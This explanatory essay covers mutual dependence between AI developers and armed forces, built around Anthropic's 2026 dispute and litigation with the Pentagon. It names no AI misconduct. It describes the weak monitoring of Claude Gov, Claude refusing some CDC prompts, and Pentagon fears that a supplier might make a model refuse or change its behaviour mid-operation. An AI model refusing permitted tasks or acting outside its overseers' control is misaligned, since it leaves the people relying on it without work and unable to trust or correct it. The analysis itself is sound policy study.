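# Mutual dependence between AI developers and the military, and its effect on strategic stability

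## Background: the parties, the 2026 dispute and the meaning of stability

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, that trains general-purpose AI models. A military establishment consists of the armed forces, the defence ministry, and the government laboratories and intelligence agencies that serve them. Each now needs the other. Armed forces want the most capable models but mostly do not build them, while developers want things only a state can give, including legal permission, security clearances, protection and access to secret data. People disagree about whether this mutual need makes conflict more or less likely, and they often fail to distinguish conflict between a company and its own government from conflict between states.

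The best-documented case is American, because Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon put emails, contract terms and sworn declarations on the public record. The Pentagon, or US Department of Defense, has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

### What a frontier model is and how armed forces use one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which developers train on very large collections of text and which can answer questions, summarise documents or write computer code on request. Given tools such as a file system or a search engine, a model can also carry out a multi-step task without further direction, which the industry calls "agentic" use. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes the most autonomous case as a system that "independently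 identifies and classifies an object as a military target" and then launches the strike. Much military use is more routine, and Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the services were using generative AI for jobs ranging from tech support to finding files.

The simplest way for a military to use a model is as a cloud service, where the model runs in a data centre and staff send it requests over a network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, qualified. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the government's purchasing agency cleared it for the most sensitive grades of unclassified cloud work. Classified networks have further requirements, and Anthropic itself needed a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18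 months of vetting. For these networks it supplies a separate version, Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. The same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) notes that Claude Gov can analyse documents marked Top Secret.

The government can also get a model through another firm's software. US defence and intelligence agencies first got Claude this way, in November 2024, through the data-analysis company Palantir. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, a command platform that it licenses to the US military and its allies. The US military uses Maven in many targeting operations. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes Maven as a store of data from sensors, data brokers and the open web, with tools that turn the data into targeting recommendations. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others are among those tools.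 Less visibly, contractors may use Claude to write code for products that they sell to the government.

Anthropic has less control over Claude Gov than over the commercial version of Claude, which has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the commercial model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and binds customers to a usage policy. The safeguards are much weaker on Claude Gov, where a monitor records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for Claude Gov is only a contractual promise that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means, and Anthropic has no direct view of what the military does with the model. The training remains, and it can limit what a government agency is able to do with a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial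 version, found that Claude refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix.

Toh and Mullins say that the military is largely "renting access" to AI, which leaves it little capacity to oversee the models and data pipelines that guide its decisions. Much of the mistrust in 2026 arose because the developer cannot watch how the military uses its models and the military cannot fully inspect them.

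### How the lead passed to companies

AI development is usually compared with that of the atomic bomb. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, contrasts the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worked in state-imposed isolation, with AI development, in which private companies have the leading role. Early AI research was more like the Manhattan Project, at least in its funding. From the 1960s, the Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA, funded much of the work at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

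Defence procurement was changing in the meantime. During the Second World War, as Toh and Mullins recount, US planners set prices and wages for arms makers and decided who got scarce materials. By the end of the 1970s the government was handing more development to industry, hoping that competition would make it faster and cheaper, and was losing much of its own ability to build and maintain systems. Budgets fell after the Cold War, and the defence firms merged into a handful. Toh and Mullins want the state to rebuild its capacity, and their view that outsourcing largely failed is open to argument, but the shift itself is not in much doubt. It went further in AI because the main advances came from outside the defence industry. A University of Toronto team showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images, and Google bought the team's start-up a year later. In 2017 Google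 researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Models then grew larger and cost more to train each year, and companies with products to sell could raise that money more readily than a defence research office.

The Pentagon responded by buying AI from technology firms. In 2017 it launched Project Maven to have them supply AI for finding targets and producing other battlefield intelligence. Google, the main partner, withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over the contract. The Pentagon took a larger step on 14 July 2025, when its Chief Digital and AI Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Albon reported that the four would develop agentic uses of AI for national security missions, which the Pentagon did not specify. Anthropic's agreement was meant to run for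 two years. The $200 million is a ceiling, and the Pentagon may have spent less.

### The 2026 dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for an any-lawful-use term, which lets the military use a model for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions.

- 9 January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an any-lawful-use term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
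- 24 February: Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept. If it refuses, he will designate it a supply-chain risk (a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which bars it from defence systems) or compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act.
- 26 February: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.
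- 27 February: President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth announces the designation.
- 3 March: Hegseth makes the designation formal in two letters, each under a different statute. Anthropic challenges them on 9 March in two courts.
- 27 August: The California court rules for Anthropic on the first statute, finding unlawful retaliation for criticism.
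- 25 September: The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upholds the designation under the second statute by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon acted on a refused contract term.
- 13 October: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

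The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that it would, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the exclusion under the second statute stands.

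### What dependence means

Each side in the dispute claimed it could do without the other. Two older pieces of social science help in judging such claims.

*Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's study of relations between states, divides dependence into sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a disruption hurts before anyone has changed policy, and vulnerability is how much it still hurts after the injured party has adjusted. In their example, two countries that each import 35 per cent of their petroleum may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can turn to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. From here on, dependence means something close to vulnerability, namely what a party would still lose if the other withdrew, after doing its best to find a substitute.

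The sociologist Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), tied dependence to power. His rule is that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

The more B values what A supplies, and the harder it is for B to get it elsewhere, the more B depends on A. Power is therefore a property of the relationship. A company can lose power when a competitor appears, even if the company's own product has not got worse.

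An imaginary army headquarters uses one company's model to translate and sort 1,000 captured documents a day. The company withdraws, and the next day the staff process only 200 by hand. The loss of 800 a day measures the headquarters' sensitivity. Six weeks later, a second company's model is processing 950 a day. The lasting loss of 50 a day, together with the switching cost (the money, time and lost performance involved in changing models), measures the headquarters' vulnerability. By Emerson's rule, the first company's power over the headquarters depends on this smaller loss. If there had been no second company in the market, that power would have depended on a loss close to the full 800.

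If the contract brought in 1 per cent of the company's revenue, and other customers take up the spare computing capacity within a week, the company's sensitivity and vulnerability are both slight, and the headquarters has little power over it through money. But if the company also needs a security clearance that only the government can issue, it may depend on the headquarters more than the headquarters depends on it.

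Emerson also described how the weaker party in an unequal relationship can rebalance it, for instance by wanting what the other party provides less or by finding other sources. The Pentagon gained other sources when it signed four developers at once in July 2025, whether or not that was the aim. Hegseth invoked these alternatives at the February meeting, when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". But his threat to use the Defense Production Act suggested that the Pentagon still depended on Anthropic, since a government has little reason to compel a supplier it can easily replace. The California court noted that using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, yet within days Hegseth designated the company a threat to it.

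Emerson's rule has two weaknesses here. It gives no common unit for comparing a clearance with a model, so the comparison is a matter of judgement. It also works best for the power to withhold something, but a state can punish as well, and counting alternative suppliers does not measure that power. Nobody in the litigation disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. The parties fought over the further measures, including Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

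In the strict sense, mutual dependence means that each side depends heavily on the other. The tie between them is then strong, but the power that each has over the other, in Emerson's terms, may cancel out, so that neither can easily dictate terms. Whether developers and armed forces depend on each other this heavily, or one depends much more than the other, is an empirical question.

### Three kinds of stability

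Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little reason to strike first or to race to build arms. The idea comes from the study of nuclear deterrence.

Crisis stability concerns the temptation to strike first in a crisis. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explained the danger with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither may want to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to. A little algebra shows what the temptation depends on. Let W be the value to a state of peace holding, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, and S the value of a war in which the enemy does, with W greater than F and F greater than S. If the state puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, waiting is worth (1 − p)W + pS. Striking is better once

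p > (W − F) / (W − S)

If W is 0, F is −50 and S is −100, the threshold is 50 per cent, so a leader who thinks an attack more likely than not does better to strike. If the enemy hides its missiles so well that striking first hardly limits the damage, F might drop to −90, which would raise the threshold to 90 per cent. This is why strategists care so much about forces that can survive an attack. The Modern War Institute essay raises the possibility that AI will make such forces, including submarines and mobile missiles, easier to find, though it adds that AI could also help the side hiding them.

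Arms-race stability exists when neither side expects to gain much by adding to its forces in peacetime, and neither fears being left exposed if it does not. It can exist without crisis stability. For example, two states might freeze their arsenals by treaty but keep their missiles in silos that a surprise attack would destroy, which would be dangerous in a crisis. The essay suggests that the reverse is also possible, because chronic uncertainty about the nuclear balance could encourage arms racing but make leaders warier of striking first.

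Relationship stability, by contrast, is a condition in which neither a developer nor its own government gains by breaking off relations or by coercing or seizing the other. This condition has failed at least twice in the United States, when Google broke off relations in 2018 and when the Pentagon turned to coercion in February 2026.

This kind of stability does not guarantee the other two. A developer and a military might be so useful to each other that neither would consider leaving, but their cooperation might lead a rival state to build faster, which would worsen the arms race. The relationship might also be stable because both parties find it convenient to hide what the models do from the public, which is a harm even if no rival reacts. Ending the relationship does not necessarily reassure foreign governments either. When Google left Project Maven, Palantir continued the work, so any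 government that had worried about Maven had as much reason to worry as before.

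## The view that mutual dependence restrains both sides

On the most hopeful account, each side behaves better because it needs the other. A state that wants a developer's next model has reason not to bully the company today, and a developer that needs the state's clearances has reason not to leave, and can object to reckless uses of its product while it stays. Companies with customers around the world also lose money when countries fight, so they should favour peace. No single author defends this whole account, which draws on bargaining theory, what Anthropic and its supporters told the public and the courts, and an old argument about trade and war.

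### The exchange of hostages

A bargainer who is open to harm can make promises that others believe. Schelling illustrated this in *The Strategy of Conflict* with a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim will gladly promise silence, but has no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do it in front of the kidnapper, who can then use it for blackmail. This leaves the victim more vulnerable, but the kidnapper can now trust the promise and let the victim go. Rulers once sent their children to live at each other's courts for much the same reason, and Schelling saw the nuclear balance of terror as a modern version of this custom.

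The economist Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to contracts. He observed that credible commitments appear mainly where someone has made an irreversible, specialised investment that is worth much less outside the relationship. The investor's partner can exploit this to extract better terms, a problem known as hold-up. A supplier will therefore hesitate to invest unless the buyer also puts something at risk. Williamson contrasted these reciprocal pledges with credible threats, which one side makes alone to gain an advantage over a rival.

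Both sides of the American relationship have made investments of this kind. Anthropic built Claude Gov and went through the long vetting for its clearance, while the Pentagon and its contractors built Claude into their work. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which three other associations joined, describes companies using Claude to write code at every level of their products. Often they cannot tell afterwards which lines Claude wrote, so they cannot cleanly remove them. Microsoft (2026), which sells the Pentagon products that contain Anthropic's models, told the California court that contractors would have to re-engineer their offerings, buy replacements and pay for legal review. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

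These are hostages only in a loose sense, since neither side handed them over as a pledge, and some serve the purpose better than others. Williamson imagined a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage. He should send the plainer one, because the other king will be less tempted to keep her. A security clearance is a good hostage by this test, since losing it hurts the developer and the state gains nothing by withholding it. A frontier model is a bad one, because the state may want it for its own sake. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get it on the state's terms. A better model gives the state more to lose from a break with the developer but also more to gain from seizure, and it is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

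A game theorist would add that dependence restrains one side only if the other would really cut it off. Anthropic largely disclaimed any intention to do this. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised that if the Pentagon dropped the company, Anthropic would help it move to another provider and keep its models available for as long as required. This was probably the responsible thing to say with military operations under way, but it also assured the Pentagon that a break would not leave it suddenly without Claude.

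### A worked example of when restraint pays

A simple repeated game with illustrative numbers shows what the restraint depends on. Suppose a state deals with one developer every year and gains 10 from each year of cooperation. If the state seizes the model or coerces the developer, it gains 25 that year but only 4 in every later year, because good researchers leave and the developer does no more than it must.

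Let d be the weight that the state puts on next year compared with this one, so that d = 0.9 means a benefit a year away counts for nine-tenths as much. Cooperating for ever is worth 10 + 10d + 10d² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − d). Coercing now is worth 25 plus a stream of 4s that starts next year. Cooperation is at least as good if

10/(1 − d) ≥ 25 + 4d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 10 ≥ 25 − 21d, so d must be at least 15/21, or about 0.71.

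Suppose good substitutes become available, so that the state can get 8 a year after a break instead of 4. The same steps now give a minimum d of 15/17, or about 0.88, for restraint. A state with d = 0.8 would have left the developer alone before the substitutes arrived, but now does better by coercing it. If the substitutes were worth the full 10, no value of d below 1 would restrain the state. Easier replacement weakens mutual restraint because the state has less to lose from a break.

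The example keeps the prize for coercion at 25 throughout, which is questionable because a state that can buy an equally good model elsewhere has less reason to seize this one. If the prize fell to 12 while the later payoff stayed at 8, the threshold would drop to 0.5. So the lesson holds best where coercion brings something a rival supplier cannot sell, such as a warning to the rest of the industry. The value of d also depends on who makes the decision. A minister who expects to leave office in a year may put very little weight on what the armed forces can buy in five years.

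### Whether other suppliers would punish the state

In the example, only the injured developer responds. Much of what Anthropic's supporters told the courts in 2026 amounts to a claim that other companies would respond too. If they did, the state's later payoff would fall below 4. If it fell to 0, the threshold would be 0.6, so even a fairly impatient state would hold back.

These supporters filed friend-of-court briefs, which let outsiders put arguments to a court. Microsoft argued that every contractor would have to plan for a new risk, and that if some gave up government work, the state would lose access to the best technology. It also complained that the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude but made the formal designation take effect immediately for contractors. TechNet and the other trade associations came closest to stating the general view. They wrote that their members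 take government work because agencies and contractors are "mutually bound" by stable rules and legal channels for disputes. They argued that if an agency could turn a disagreement over contract terms into a national security finding, companies would "rationally recalculate" whether the business was worth the risk.

Retired commanders made the argument on military grounds. Newsday (2026) reported that 22 former senior officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, accused Hegseth of misusing his authority for "retribution". They warned that sudden uncertainty about a technology embedded in military platforms could put soldiers at risk during operations. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the group also feared for the long-term survival of partnerships between the Pentagon and technology companies.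 According to *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (MLex, 2026), former service secretaries made a similar argument in the appeals court in April, calling the designation a dangerous step for the military's civilian leadership.

When Anthropic filed its main appeal brief on 22 April, nobody had filed in that court in support of the Pentagon. But many of those who filed in support of Anthropic had interests of their own, Microsoft most plainly, and they mostly offered predictions. The first evidence suggested instead that other suppliers would not hold back. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported that OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, and seemed to have accepted terms that Anthropic had refused.

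Economic historians have studied a similar problem among medieval merchants. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast asked why rulers encouraged foreign traders to form guilds, even though guilds made the traders stronger. A ruler who robbed one merchant lost little if only that merchant stayed away, so merchants had little reason to believe his promise of safety. Once a guild could call all its members away, a ruler who robbed one merchant risked losing the trade of them all. Merchants could then believe the promise, and trade grew after guilds formed.

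AI developers have nothing like a guild. The closest thing in 2026 was an open letter, also reported by Nolan, in which nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to refuse the same two uses Anthropic had refused. The employees could not bind their companies. A pact among the developers themselves might restrain the state, but the history of guilds gives some reason for caution. Some scholars think guilds were cartels from the start, and even if they were not, those that survived after states grew strong enough to protect merchants often became cartels.

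### The developer as an outside check

A developer's objections can restrain the state even if the state does not fear losing a supplier. A developer that must agree to the terms of use can object to a use that the law allows or does not address, and it may know better than the customer where its product fails. Anthropic defended its two limits on roughly these grounds.

Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on the grounds that it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model can assemble them into a picture of a person's life, and do this for a whole population. If he is right, a promise to obey the law offers little protection. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology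 supported him on this point in a filing where they described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and argued that existing law is inadequate (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracies, and acknowledged that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he objected to using today's frontier models in fully autonomous weapons because he thought they were not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human involved, and that the necessary oversight did not exist. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. Better models and oversight might one day remove this objection, but not his objection to surveillance, which grows stronger as models improve.

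According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon had worked under both of the company's restrictions for more than a year without objecting, and a Pentagon agency had granted the Top Secret clearance while they were in force. Amodei had told officials that he knew of no operation that a restriction had obstructed. The company said that it had never asked to approve military decisions, and argued that a saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's terms quietly instead of refusing them in public.

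The Pentagon said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions. If so, accepting the limits would have restricted it little and made its assurance easier to believe. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the two sides might have meant different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance". Anthropic's spokesperson told the magazine that the last offer included legal wording that would let the Pentagon set the safeguards aside at will.

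Employees of rival companies also argued for an outside check, in an amicus brief supporting Anthropic. Nolan counted more than 30 signatories from Google and OpenAI on 10 March, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and Lima-Strong and Hendrix counted nearly 50 two weeks later. All signed in a personal capacity. *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (Zeff, 2026) reports that they called developers' own restrictions a vital safeguard where the law is silent. They also thought the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and found another supplier instead of punishing Anthropic, which they thought would discourage people in the field from discussing the risks of AI openly. This worry is relevant to an outside check because outsiders learn about many of these risks from people who build the models. In June, Google and OpenAI employees made a further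 filing in California on the dangers of lethal weapons that operate without human oversight, according to *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026).

Anthropic's legal defence suggests that the company is a weak check on the military. To rebut the charge that it might sabotage operations, it stressed how little it can see or do once the military has deployed a model, which would make violations hard to detect. By its own account, Anthropic could still influence the model before deployment. It could also refuse to sign and explain why, and this did bring the Pentagon's demand to public attention.

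A company will also object only to uses that trouble it. Four civil and digital rights groups, including the Center for Constitutional Rights, filed a brief in support of neither side. Lima-Strong and Hendrix reported that the groups argued the Pentagon's existing use of Claude was illegal because it gave people too little time to judge whether a target was lawful. The groups accused the Pentagon and Anthropic of jointly committing war crimes in Iran. The litigation did not depend on this accusation, but it shows how little the two limits cover. Neither would stop the military from using Claude to propose targets faster than a person can properly assess them.

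The appeals court's September ruling made the role riskier for any company that takes it on. CCIA, a trade association that had joined the TechNet brief, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority looked at what a supplier does, not at its motive. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a certain threat to the supply chain, however openly it states the limit. While the ruling stands, a developer risks exclusion for doing what the employees wanted.

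### Trade, war and the expectation of future exchange

The last part of the hopeful view concerns war between states. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that peace is the natural effect of trade. Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable, because an invader would wreck the credit and commerce on which its own wealth depended. Later statistical studies reached conflicting results. John Oneal and Bruce Russett (1997) found that after 1950, countries that traded heavily with each other had fewer military disputes, while Katherine Barbieri (1996) found that close trade ties made disputes more likely between 1870 and 1938.

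A developer with customers on several continents would lose sales in a major war, so on this theory it should use its influence with its own government to discourage one. But American frontier developers have little business to protect in China, the country that matters most here. Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it campaigned for strong export controls on chips. Its customers in allied countries give it a stake in peace with states that the United States was unlikely to fight anyway. Anthropic's supporters also appealed to international rivalry. TechNet and its partners warned that the designation would embolden China's efforts to export its state-backed AI, and the Google and OpenAI employees warned of damage to American competitiveness. A company can hold these views and still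 dread a war, but it has at least some commercial interest in its country staying ahead.

Kenneth Waltz rejected the premise that ties bring peace. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that close interdependence means more contact and so more occasions for conflict, and he noted that some of the bloodiest wars have been civil wars among closely connected people. He thought states that depend on something will try to control it or to need it less. The Pentagon tried both in 2026 with Anthropic, which until then had been the only one of its peers approved for classified networks, according to Newsday. Hegseth threatened to compel the company to cooperate, and officials looked to move its classified work to Google, OpenAI and xAI.

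Waltz was writing about states, which have no authority above them. A company and its own government are both subject to courts, which ought to make their promises to each other more reliable. Schelling noted that the right to be sued is valuable to a company, because few people would sign a contract with one that could freely break its word. That right is also valuable to a government that buys from private firms, which is why contractors cared so much about how the courts would rule.

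Dale Copeland answered both camps in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996), arguing that the current level of trade matters less than whether leaders expect it to last. A dependent state has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but a reason to attack before it grows weaker if it expects to be cut off. The usual example is Japan, which relied on American oil, lost it to an embargo in 1941 and went to war within months. By this reasoning, the chip controls that Amodei supports may weaken China's reasons for restraint, because they leave it with less future trade to protect.

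Copeland's point also applies to the worked example. If the developer might leave regardless of what the state does, and the state would then get the same 4 a year, the state will cooperate only if d multiplied by the chance that the developer will still be there next year is at least 0.71. A state with d = 0.9 will cooperate if it is sure the developer will stay. If it sees a one-in-four chance of losing the developer, the product falls to 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, and it does better by coercing.

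Copeland's theory fits the timing of the American dispute fairly well. The Pentagon relied on Claude about as much in the summer of 2025 as it did the following winter, but the two sides had reason to expect a break only in the winter. Even then, they misread each other. On 4 March the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close", and Anthropic received the formal notice of its designation later that day. The theory does not explain why the Pentagon asked for new terms, although that request and Anthropic's refusal put the future of the exchange in doubt.

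## The view that no supplier should hold a veto over lawful military use

The Pentagon says it asked for new terms because the old ones gave a private company too much say over how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks with Anthropic, said in a podcast interview that he took over the AI portfolio six months into his job, read the contracts and found 25 pages of restrictions. He recalled telling the company that Boeing and Lockheed do not decide where the military flies the planes it buys from them. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, by a retired naval officer who blogs as CDR Salamander (2026), includes this part of the transcript.

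People who hold this view believe that once the armed forces rely on a product, its maker should not decide which lawful operations they may use it for, though they disagree about whether Anthropic's two limits were wise. Hegseth's any-lawful-use term writes this principle into the contract by having the developer give up the right to add its own conditions.

### Who answers for war

Voters can remove a president who wages war badly, and Congress can cut off funding, but neither can dismiss a company's directors. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) quotes Michael refusing to let any company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed".

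The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, filed the only amicus brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, its chief legal affairs officer, O'Neill (2026), argued that a company cannot sell world-changing technology to the military and then claim a right to decide when the country may use it in its own defence. She said that control of operations cannot rest with "a private permission structure". Her colleague Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but wrote that it cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

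Some supporters of Anthropic's limits accept much of this argument. An essay in Tech Policy Press agreed with both limits and called the designation a brazen abuse of power, but held that only the people and their elected representatives should set such rules. On this view, a gap in surveillance law should be filled by a new law, and a company that fills it by contract is making public policy without having been elected to do so.

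The argument is weaker where Congress has not legislated. Hegseth created the any-lawful-use requirement by memorandum, without a vote in Congress. Where no statute covers a new use of AI, the executive's own lawyers decide whether it is lawful. According to Pirate Wires, Michael replied that the Pentagon already works under many restrictions, policies and safety tests, some its own and some set by other regulators. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, and a contract that permits every lawful use does not require it to follow them.

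The comparison with Boeing also fits Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on mass surveillance. An aircraft maker tells the air force how fast and how heavily loaded a plane can safely fly. Amodei presented Anthropic's proposals in similar terms in an email of 15 January. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that they came from knowledge of how "these particular models behave", and not from second-guessing the Pentagon on operations. That is a fair description of the limit on autonomous weapons, but the limit on mass surveillance does not depend on Claude being unreliable. And an air force can exceed a manufacturer's safe speed at its own risk, whereas Anthropic's limits bound the Pentagon by contract.

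Another difficulty is that government officials had agreed to the limits, and a condition that a buyer freely accepts is not much of a veto. To call the limits a veto, AFPI and Michael have to show that the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude so heavily that it could no longer easily refuse them.

### Whether the tool will work when a commander needs it

The operational argument is that the military needs suppliers it can rely on. The Republic reported that the dispute followed a debate over using AI in Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, and that Michael wanted "a reliable, steady partner" for work on autonomous weapons. In the podcast interview, he said he had put two cases to Anthropic. In one, a swarm of drones attacks a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and AI separates the real drones from the decoys and aims a laser. He said Anthropic thought it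 could work on that. In the other, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves two minutes to respond, and he said Anthropic's answer was to call them.

Michael said that Anthropic later denied this, but that 20 people had been in the room. He gave a less vivid account under oath, telling the California court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even on Michael's account, Anthropic was offering exceptions to its own rule, although a phone call would be useless if the military had only two minutes to act.

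CDR Salamander compared suppliers' limits on military use to the "national caveats" he had to plan around at NATO's headquarters in Kabul. A district might have 2,500 allied troops, of whom only 100 came from a country that let them fight. Those caveats were a nuisance, but planners could look them up in advance. Limits do more damage when nobody knows how they apply until the military has to act. For example, a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" may or may not cover shooting down a missile with nobody aboard. Thayer relied on this kind of uncertainty to argue that a supplier's power to withhold a critical technology or set conditions on its use creates a risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

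Michael's official memorandum of 2 March went further, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government largely gave up this claim in the California case, where it did not dispute that Anthropic lacks access to deployed models. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new one before approving it for use. The remaining concern is about the next version, because a military that wants to keep up must keep taking new models, and the developer decides how to train each of them. The D.C. Circuit accepted this part of the argument in September.

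### The questioned operation

On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the military had used Claude during the raid itself, but could not establish for what purpose. Someone at Anthropic then spoke with Palantir, and the two sides describe the conversation differently.

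A senior official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military had used its software in the raid, which suggested that the company might not approve. Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the company had discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

*Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports the version Michael gave on another podcast in March. The Pentagon and Palantir took the inquiry as a possible threat to their access. Michael wondered what would happen if the software went down, or refused a task, during the next such raid. He raised this with Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised, he said, that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

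His memorandum, written a few days before that podcast, says that Anthropic's "leadership" questioned a use that the existing contract clearly permitted. In a later declaration he attributed the remark to one unnamed executive, speaking to a software vendor. The California court could not tell from the government's file whether this executive had questioned Claude's ability to do the task or the legality or morality of the operation. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) notes, in the Pentagon's favor, that Anthropic suggested to the appeals court that the episode was a misunderstanding, although press reports Anthropic had itself put into evidence said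 it had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid.

Anthropic did not withhold anything in any of these accounts. The episode also cannot explain the original demand, since the Pentagon had asked for an any-lawful-use term the previous autumn. It is better evidence of how exposed the Pentagon felt. One remark to a contractor alarmed the department's leaders because they had no second model to turn to.

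### How hold-up works

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), by the economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, gives a general account of this predicament. In its main example, a publisher hires a printing press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs, including the cost of buying and installing the press. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment almost to $3,500, and the owner will still do better by accepting than by leaving. The economists call the $2,000 difference an appropriable quasi-rent, the part of an investment's return that a partner can take because the investment is worth less to anyone else.

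Here the publisher exploits the owner of the press, but the buyer can also be the party with an investment to lose. Williamson described how this happens in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). At first, the buyer can play many competing suppliers off against each other. It then picks one and spends money and effort that pay off only with that supplier. No contract can cover everything that might happen later, so the two eventually have to bargain again, and by then the other bidders are no longer close substitutes. Williamson called this change from an open market to two parties that depend on each other the "fundamental transformation".

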